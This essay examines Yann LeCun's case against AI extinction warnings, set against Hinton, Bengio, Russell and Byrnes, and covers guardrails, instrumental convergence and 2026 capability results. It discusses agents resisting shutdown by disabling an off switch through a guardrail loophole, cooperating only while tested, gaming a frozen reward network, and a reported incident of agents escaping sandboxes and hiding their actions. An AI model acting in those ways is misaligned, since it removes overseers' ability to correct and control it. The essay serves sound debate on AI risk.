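# Yann LeCun's case against AI extinction warnings

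## LeCun's position and the warnings it answers

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for their work on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Almost all AI today is based on deep learning. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, until late 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, which Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes as a Paris company building world models for industry. A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts the results of an action.

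Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that advanced AI could end humanity, and LeCun has publicly said they are wrong. A few terms recur in the dispute. Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its own future, so it includes a future in which people survive but machines rule them. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

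### The warnings

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 AI scientists signed it, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that argues the danger is extreme. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but LeCun did not. That October, VentureBeat reported, Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other experts in urging companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

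Hinton's argument does not depend on a malicious machine or owner. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, summarises an interview in which Hinton imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that getting rid of people would achieve this. A really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better, and would leave them alone. Greater intelligence would prevent that error, but a system with almost any goal could still work out subgoals of its own, such as staying in operation until the task is done. If it is much smarter than its users, Hinton thinks, it will often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". The general thesis that very different goals give a capable agent the same reasons to stay running and gain resources is called instrumental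 convergence.

Bengio grew alarmed at about the same time as Hinton. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, he writes that he long minimised his colleagues' arguments because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made him stop doing this. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he felt "desperate" for a while because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He has since come to believe that a technical solution exists.

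Bengio's public statements have nonetheless become more urgent. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. He wants governments to license the most advanced systems as they license medicines and aircraft, and developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. He also said in the speech that he was confident people can create AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Two months later, CBS News headlined an interview with him *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). As of November 2026, Bengio therefore agrees with LeCun that controllable AI is possible, but doubts that companies racing one another will build it in time.

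### LeCun's two claims

LeCun holds that the fear of human extinction from AI is unfounded and that voicing it does harm. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, warnings about a real danger could still serve the interests of a few companies.

LeCun put the first claim most memorably at a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, where he told the BBC that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) gives his reasons. He called the idea that AI will take over the world "a projection of human nature on machines". He said that AI will run in a data centre that has an off switch, and that its makers will not build a design they realise is unsafe. He compared asking in 2023 how to make human-level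 AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and when engineers did, they made it extremely reliable.

LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He is confident because he believes people will keep control of such machines. He proposes to keep that control through objective-driven AI, in which a system acts only by choosing plans that best meet objectives its designers set. His confidence also rests on how he expects developers to behave. In *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, Kahn (2023) quotes him as saying at the same event that humans "are not stupid enough" to hand unlimited power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, closed environments from which a system should be unable to reach the outside world.

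By October 2026 LeCun had not changed his conclusion. In an interview reported in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" referred to a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents rather than to extinction. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

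In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called the same events a "real-world preview" of losing control, and he told the Security Council that agents had acted against instructions. Each description fits part of what happened. People had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, so the aim came from humans, but Hinton points out that the agents also conspired to hide their actions from researchers. LeCun's diagnosis, however, is in tension with his own 2023 argument, which relied on developers to test powerful systems in sound sandboxes. He now says that a leading developer failed to make one and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, the people who could have prevented the failure did not.

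In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun again called an AI takeover science fiction and spoke against slowing development (reported by the Korean journalist 박, 2026, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, because progress comes gradually in many fields, no system with superhuman powers will appear overnight. One of his supporting arguments had changed since 2023, when he agreed with critics that LLMs were unsafe and hard to steer and predicted that developers would abandon them within a few years. In Seoul he said that developers can tune LLMs to withhold dangerous answers.

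LeCun thinks the risk is small, but he has offered comparisons rather than a probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that any estimate of p(doom), the insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is a wild guess, but that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A better-known version, "less likely than an asteroid", appears in the *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, a campaign group on the other side of the argument. The nuclear comparison is safer to attribute to him, because PauseAI's list gives the asteroid one second-hand and without a period of time. The two comparisons imply very different levels of risk. The last asteroid to cause a mass extinction struck about 66 million years ago, so the chance of another in any one century is almost nil, whereas a risk well below that of nuclear war could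 still be large enough to justify a good deal of precaution.

The second claim, about harm, began as a point about competition. LeCun argued in Paris that companies supporting licences for large AI models wanted to quash open-source rivals and poorer start-ups. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. In a post that autumn, quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that some of their leaders were "genuinely worried" but exaggerated the danger, and that a superiority complex led them to think they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. By 2026 he was also objecting to the fear that such warnings cause. Forlini quotes him as saying that talk of AI killing everyone, from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, is "incredibly destructive for everybody", including a terrified public, and terrible marketing for the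 industry.

### The Munk Debate

Nine days after the Paris event, LeCun argued the first claim before a sold-out hall in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

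Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system then failed, and the organisers collected the second vote by email. The recording briefly shows a split of 61% to 39%, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point drop in support, to 64%. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won. Nearly two-thirds of the voters still thought that AI posed an existential threat, and a three-point change in an emailed vote could easily reflect who replied.

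The debate is more useful for showing where the speakers failed to address each other's arguments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, reviewed it in *Munk AI debate* (2023). He noted that LeCun denied the threat because he expected engineers to solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire in cities, which seldom spreads from district to district because fire departments and building codes stop it. An outside observer can fairly call city-wide fire a minor problem, while the fire chief can fairly call it extremely serious and think about it every day.

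Byrnes thought this mix-up explained only a little of the confusion on stage. It matters more for reading LeCun, because when he says there is "no threat", he is partly predicting that somebody will do the fire chief's job. A long record supports that prediction for cities, but there is no record yet for machines that outsmart people. Part of the dispute is whether anyone will do the job if everyone accepts that there is nothing to fear.

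The speakers also switched between debating the motion and debating when human-level AI would arrive. LeCun accepted that it might arrive in five to twenty years, though from research like his own rather than from LLMs. Bengio and Tegmark gave a similar range and thought LLMs were a good reason to expect it. Mitchell didn't expect human-level AI in the foreseeable future, and considered even discussing it a distraction from present harms such as misinformation and bias. LeCun's timeline was therefore closer to his opponents' than to that of Mitchell, his debate partner. All four also strayed into policy, as if believing in the danger meant wanting a ban. Byrnes puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years above 10%, yet he mildly opposed the ban on large training runs that others were proposing at the time.

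Byrnes says he disagrees with LeCun mainly about engineering. LeCun believes he knows in outline how to build an obedient human-level AI, while Byrnes believes the same design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests.

### The argument from expert opinion

In the autumn of 2023, Hinton made a different argument on the social network X. He wrote that LeCun thinks the risk of an AI takeover is tiny only because he gives great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of many "equally qualified experts". LeCun replied that Hinton and those experts were making wrong assumptions. Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* quotes both posts.

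Hinton's point is partly arithmetic. Suppose half of the qualified people put the risk at 10% and the other half at 0.01%. Someone who gives every expert equal weight gets about 5%. To get below 0.1%, that person would have to give the worried half less than one hundredth of the total weight, which takes great confidence in one's own side of a dispute among peers. This is a bigger problem for LeCun than for the people he criticises, because his case depends on the risk being close to zero, while theirs requires only a risk worth acting on.

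His reply is still legitimate. Averaging works well when experts reach their judgements independently, but if they all reason from the same mistaken premise, ten experts are little better evidence than one. LeCun says the mistaken premises are that superhuman AI is just around the corner and that it will share the characteristics of current LLMs. His reply is only as strong as his certainty that those premises are wrong and that the danger depends on them.

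Hinton's argument also applies to his own estimates. The companion site's page puts his independent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, while The Conversation cites him for a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. The figures may cover different periods, but the lower one is roughly what one would expect if he adjusted the higher one to allow for his many less worried colleagues. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, comes close to both of LeCun's claims in Cerf (2026). He calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and thinks it very harmful that such talk has become the dominant discourse.

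Counting the names on each side settles little. The signatories of the Statement chose themselves, an editor chose the five, and skill at building neural networks doesn't prove that someone can forecast their effects on society. The disagreement is good evidence that the question is open, which is a reason to distrust any probability estimate very near zero or one, but it can't show which assumptions are mistaken. The companion site, which argues that LeCun is badly wrong, draws much the same lesson. It says that a lack of consensus is the mark of an immature field and that readers should examine the arguments themselves.

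## Would advanced AI resist human control?

LeCun expects AI to stay under control mainly because he thinks the drives to survive and dominate come from evolution, not from intelligence itself. He made this argument in September 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people assume that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together. AI did not evolve by natural selection, they argued, so it will have no instinct to survive or rule unless someone builds one in.

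Zador and LeCun supported this with examples from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. In both species the males fight over females, which suggested to Zador and LeCun that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The examples are good evidence that intelligence can exist without that urge, but they don't show that a capable agent without it would be safe. It might still take control of something because control helps with its task.

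### The coffee robot

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a commenter objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it couldn't make money while switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then put the point mathematically. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the thread.

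Russell said in a magazine interview that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He later made the same point with a toy Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has probability *p* of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it ignores the button, and for certain if it presses it. Pressing is therefore the best choice for any *p* above zero, although the model contains no hatred, fear or survival instinct.

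LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody builds them. He also argued that the robot would lose its interest in preserving itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would put safeguards in the objective and keep a way to add more when unforeseen problems appeared. He added that any machine is open to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing power.

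Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, so it would seldom be a robot's best plan. This is a fair criticism of the toy model, in which pressing the button carries no penalty. But the argument relies on people's ability to retaliate, which would shrink as machines became more capable. LeCun's first answer also works better for the coffee task than for the stock market task, which never ends.

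LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary correction of a bad objective. Russell replied that it proved his own point, since competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both of them, but Facebook's algorithm could not foresee the change and act to prevent it, and a more advanced system might be able to. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to resist such a change, because it is less likely to achieve its present objective if someone replaces that objective.

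By the end, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that people must be able to update an AI's objective, because nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed one. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objectives were bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental convergence is one explanation of how that could happen.

LeCun also said in the thread that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies to meet an objective in the real world. He published a proposal for such a machine three years later.

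### How objective-driven AI would work

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides an agent into modules. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and an actor module proposes a series of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each of them. The actor adjusts the plan to lower the total cost and carries out the first action or first few, then the whole process repeats. Engineers call this method model-predictive control and have used versions of it for decades. In LeCun's design, unlike the classical version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function.

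The cost of a state *s* is the sum of two parts:

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix in advance. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what IC measures. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs and can direct the agent towards subgoals. IC and TC are each a weighted sum of smaller terms. The agent adds up C(*s*) over all the states it expects a plan to produce, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

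In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) defines guardrails as immutable terms in the objective that ensure safety. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. A plan that reaches the goal by harming someone should therefore have a high cost, and the agent should reject it before acting.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work and how it could fail. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 10 for failing a task, and leaving its off switch alone carries a 10% chance that someone shuts it down before it finishes. The expected penalty for leaving the switch alone is then 0.1 × 10 = 1. Disabling the switch removes that penalty, so without a guardrail the agent disables it. Now suppose the designers add a guardrail that imposes a penalty of 100 for disabling the switch,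 but only 0.5 for one unfamiliar way of doing so. The agent would then leave the switch alone unless it found the unfamiliar method, which it would use because 0.5 is less than 1.

| Plan | Cost without guardrail | Cost with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 1 |
| Disable it in a familiar way | 0 | 100 |
| Disable it in the unfamiliar way | 0 | 0.5 |

If the agent knows only the familiar way to disable the switch, the guardrail keeps it obedient. If it finds the unfamiliar way, it disables the switch, because 0.5 is less than 1. Multiplying the guardrail's scores by ten would block this plan by raising its score to 5, but a plan with a guardrail score of zero would stay at zero. The agent searches for the lowest-scoring plan it can find, so one such mistake may be enough to defeat the guardrail, and a better planner will find more of them.

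LeCun's paper raises two further difficulties. First, the agent can turn a practised plan into a quick reaction, like a human habit, and then act without consulting the world model or the cost module. A guardrail affects such a reaction only through what the agent learned earlier. Second, LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and outside modification so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. In 2019, however, he relied on people being able to change a bad objective. The two positions are compatible if designers seal the intrinsic cost while an agent is running and replace it between versions, though the agent would still have to let them replace it.

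### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the Munk Debate, had by then examined this design in detail in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He asks what code the designers should put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper suggests equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, but Byrnes points out that each would give an agent a reason to escape control. For example, a robot that avoids a low battery and realises that people may decide not to recharge it has a reason to charm them into recharging it or to secure its own power supply. By Zador and LeCun's reasoning, this robot would have a survival drive, because its designers gave it one.

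Byrnes argues that leaving out those three drives would not be enough, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human company and praise rewarding and finding human pain unpleasant. He doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. Developers would train a neural network to predict these ratings, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. An agent could get nearly perfect scores from this network by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they thanked it.

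Byrnes doesn't predict that particular outcome, but he worries more generally that the design relies in two places on judgements about situations unlike any in training. The frozen network must rate scenes that its human raters never saw, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans that nobody has tried. In both cases, the agent's search for low costs would steer it towards the errors. The 0.5 in the table represents such an error. Researchers don't know how to make neural networks reliable against this kind of search.

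Byrnes admits that his critique may rest on a wrong guess about what LeCun intends. He also accepts that kind humans are some evidence that a kind machine is possible, though he thinks kindness might depend on growing up in a human body among other people. One reader objected that the intrinsic cost would score the world model's abstract description of a scene instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease the first problem, but thought it could make the rating harder, because people would have to label descriptions they can't easily interpret. Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections.

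In his MIT slides from that July, LeCun raises a closely related issue without mentioning Byrnes. He lists planning with inaccurate world models and "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" among the problems still to solve, but concludes that guardrails can make these systems safe. He treats the problem as one research task among several, whereas Byrnes wants researchers to solve it before the rest. Byrnes fears that they could otherwise discover, and even publish, a way to build powerful, selfish AI before anyone knows how to build friendly AI.

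### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, Hinton's and LeCun's views appeared to converge. Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would not work. He expected a superintelligent AI to have a strong desire to survive and gain more control, according to Fortune (2025). The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" towards people.

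LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of objective-driven AI, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*. LeCun's two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He would also add many simple rules, such as one in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* that a robot should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared guardrails to evolved parental instincts, which also lead people to protect helpless animals of other species.

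Both men therefore think that designers must deliberately give AI a concern for people. They disagree about obedience, which Hinton expects to fail and LeCun puts among his main guardrails. LeCun has kept to this view, saying in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs doctoral students who may be cleverer. But professors can rely on students to share ordinary human motives, which designers have yet to build into AI. Byrnes's objection also applies to Hinton's idea, because neither Hinton's proposal nor LeCun's includes a way to write care or empathy as an objective that a clever planner could not satisfy in some perverse way.

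Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's concern about machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Bengio would rather avoid the problem by building what he calls Scientist AI, which would answer questions truthfully and have no goals, Fortune reported in January 2026. Such a system would have no task to fail, so it would lack the coffee robot's reason to stay switched on. But its main purpose would be to understand the world, and companies are already selling agents that act in it.

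### Can engineers learn from failure?

LeCun accepts that the first guardrails may be flawed. In the 2019 debate he expected mistakes, and compared them to early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts. He later used the turbojet to make the same point, that engineers never solve safety once and for all but build something, find its faults and refine it. Engineers did have to build jet engines to learn much of what makes them safe. On the slides, his answer to the alignment problem is trial and error in sandboxes.

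The comparison with aircraft is weaker for extinction risk because there might be no second attempt if people lost control of a superintelligent AI. When an early jetliner crashed, investigators could study the wreckage and manufacturers could change the next aircraft. Testing may also tell engineers less about a planning agent than about an engine. A turbine blade behaves much the same on a test stand as in flight under the same load, but an agent might cooperate during a test only because cooperating there best serves its objective. Byrnes warns of this kind of cooperation, which ends when the situation changes.

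LeCun's best answer, which he gave in Seoul in October 2026, is that progress will be gradual. Weaker systems would then fail first, in ways that people could survive and learn from. Bengio had already doubted in the 2019 debate that people could keep surviving and learning from failures indefinitely. He wrote that more capable agents find it easier to exploit a flaw in their objectives, and that each flaw does more damage, which leaves less time to react.

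Competition could shorten that time further. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. Governments helped aviation deal with such pressures by certifying aircraft before they carried passengers. Bengio wants governments to license advanced AI in much the same way, so the jet engine is an awkward example for an opponent of licensing.

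LeCun argues that if a reckless developer builds bad AI, good AI will stop it. In 2019 he described defensive systems as a police force with authority over machines only, and on the MIT slides he predicted that criminals' AI would be inferior to the "Good Guys' AI police". This is plausible where defenders are numerous and better equipped, and where the criminals' AI isn't much more capable than the defenders'. But the police AI would also need to be under human control, so LeCun is assuming that someone has already solved the problem in dispute.

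LeCun also suggested that if an AI became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, an equally powerful AI could set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another, the discriminator, learns to spot them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the first network settles on a single kind of output. A fixed guardrail facing an agent that keeps improving is similar to that fixed discriminator.

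### The evidence of 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed the sandboxes and said that the agents had done what people asked. His explanation is compatible with Russell's argument. If the agents were only carrying out their task, they broke into another company's systems because it was useful for that task, without any drive to dominate. Hinton's observation that they conspired to hide their actions is harder to reconcile with LeCun's account, unless concealment was part of the task. The agents crossed a boundary that people had set, but this is less serious than a lasting refusal to be switched off and falls far short of the takeover that Hinton fears.

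LeCun could reply that the incident counts only against LLMs, which he has long called unsafe. He wrote on the MIT slides that they "are not controllable" and that fixing this would require a major redesign. The reply would be stronger if he had kept to that position. His October 2026 remark that developers can tune LLMs is consistent with it if tuning makes harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. His claim that the July agents did exactly as people asked is harder to reconcile with it, because LLM agents that do what people ask are more controllable than he said in 2023. If they don't do what people ask, better sandboxes would contain the problem without removing its cause.

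Nobody has yet built a human-level objective-driven AI system to test, so the evidence can't refute LeCun's proposal, and he has no safety record to cite for it. A new architecture wouldn't remove the human failing that he blames for the July incident, because developers would still have to design the guardrails well and test them properly.

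## Are language models a path to dangerous AI?

LeCun's other main reason for calm is that he thinks companies are building the wrong kind of AI. He told the New York Times that LLMs "are not a path to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence", in an interview that *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes at length. If he is right, the systems that Hinton and Bengio fear will have to come from another line of research.

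### What LeCun thinks language models lack

An LLM learns by predicting the next word, which works because the vocabulary is finite and the model can give every possible next word a probability. LeCun says nobody knows how to do the same for the next frame of a video, because there are too many possible frames and most of their detail is unpredictable (LeCun and Manyika). He thinks an AI system must instead learn abstract descriptions that leave out the unpredictable details, as the ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking any molecule. He thinks LLMs have no such model of the physical world, which is why AI can pass the bar exam but there are no domestic robots.

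He also says that LLMs can't plan, because a pure LLM produces one word after another without searching among alternatives. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that almost none of the new AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Finally, he argues that developers can train a model on common questions but never on all the rare ones, so a system that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic.

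LeCun accepts that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to choose among them. He calls this a very primitive kind of search and says that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". This limits his argument, because the products that companies build around LLMs may not share the flaws of pure LLMs.

His talks often include a comparison with a small child. In the version he gave in early 2024, a large LLM had read about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has some two million optic nerve fibres, which he took to carry ten bytes a second each:

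16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child had therefore taken in more than fifty times as much data. In later versions LeCun cut his estimate for each fibre to one byte a second and raised the figure for the LLM's training text to about 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which makes the two totals roughly equal. The fifty-fold gap depended largely on one uncertain number. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of sight is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind learn to reason perfectly well. LeCun's more modest point, that people learn a great deal by looking and touching that nobody writes down, still holds.

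### Do errors compound?

In 2023 LeCun also had a mathematical argument that LLMs were doomed. Suppose that each step of an answer has a probability *e* of taking it outside the set of correct answers, and that the errors are independent. The probability that an answer of *n* steps is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

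The arithmetic is correct, but real errors are not independent. They tend to cluster in answers where the model has misinterpreted the question, while other answers tend to be right throughout. In an extreme case, 1% of answers would be wrong at every step and the rest would contain no errors. The average error rate would still be 1% per step, but 99% of answers would be right, however long they were.

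The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step also had a 20% chance of fixing the problem at each later step, it would be on track about 95% of the time in the long run (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01)), and a longer answer would not lower that figure. The 20% is invented, but models do now review their work, run their own code and correct mistakes.

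LeCun still makes a looser version of the argument. In the January 2026 interview, he said that as AI systems take on more complex tasks, their mistakes pile up like cars after a collision on a highway. This claim is most plausible when a wrong step is hard for the model or anyone else to detect.

### The exception for coding and mathematics

Reliable checking makes a model much more likely to solve a long problem, because the model can try again after a mistake. If one attempt at a 100-step problem succeeds 37% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 99% of the time, and the checker will identify a correct answer. On a 1,000-step problem, checking every 100 steps lets the model redo only the faulty stretch. It would write about 27 stretches on average, compared with ten if it made no mistakes.

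In his keynote at UN Open Source Week, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026) transcribes, LeCun said that LLM-based systems are "not very smart" and mostly store and repeat knowledge, except in coding and mathematics, where they can "invent new things a little bit". He said these fields differ because the reasoning takes place largely in the language itself and because a computer can check a new program or theorem. Developers can therefore let a model produce answers, check them automatically and train it on the results. He said AI systems can improve themselves in this way, but hardly at all in other domains.

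LeCun concluded that human-level AI won't arrive in the next two or three years. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were "on a good path" towards it. Both statements fit his forecast at the 2023 Munk Debate that it would take five to twenty years. That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong.

His forecast about LLMs has done worse. At the same debate he predicted that they would soon be obsolete, but three and a half years later the leading AI systems are still built on them. If "soon" meant five years, he has until mid-2028. He could also argue that today's systems, with their added search and checking, are the redesign he was asking for. But companies built those systems by extending LLMs, which suggests that LLMs were not a dead end.

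Other cautious forecasters have also underestimated progress in the domains LeCun exempts. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

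METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If a model's risk of failure were constant, as in LeCun's formula, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work, and a 27-hour horizon would mean about 2.5%. So even if errors compound, developers have been making them much rarer.

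The exact figures deserve some caution, partly because METR changed the tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that an estimate of about 12 hours for a model early in the year had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks behind the 27-hour figure also have checkable answers, so the result falls under LeCun's exception.

So does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. By the formula, a model with even a one-in-a-million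 chance of error per line would almost certainly fail to write 17 million correct lines in a row, but with a checker it can keep correcting them.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, another critic of LLMs, stresses that an exceptional mathematician, Levent Alpöge, guided Claude for months (Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). Alpöge agrees that the approach needed guidance, but says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). LeCun's exception covers the proof but understates it, because solving the most famous problem in mathematics is more than inventing new things "a little bit".

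After the proof, LeCun again pointed out that AI can't do physical tasks that a child learns naturally, according to the French podcast Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* He had made the same case in Seoul in October, saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

Robotics is therefore the best place to test LeCun's view, and the results are mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a trial in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints by writing and running code. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep its notes and code for ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, playing every melody on a toy piano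 and fitting every part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry got into the washing machine.

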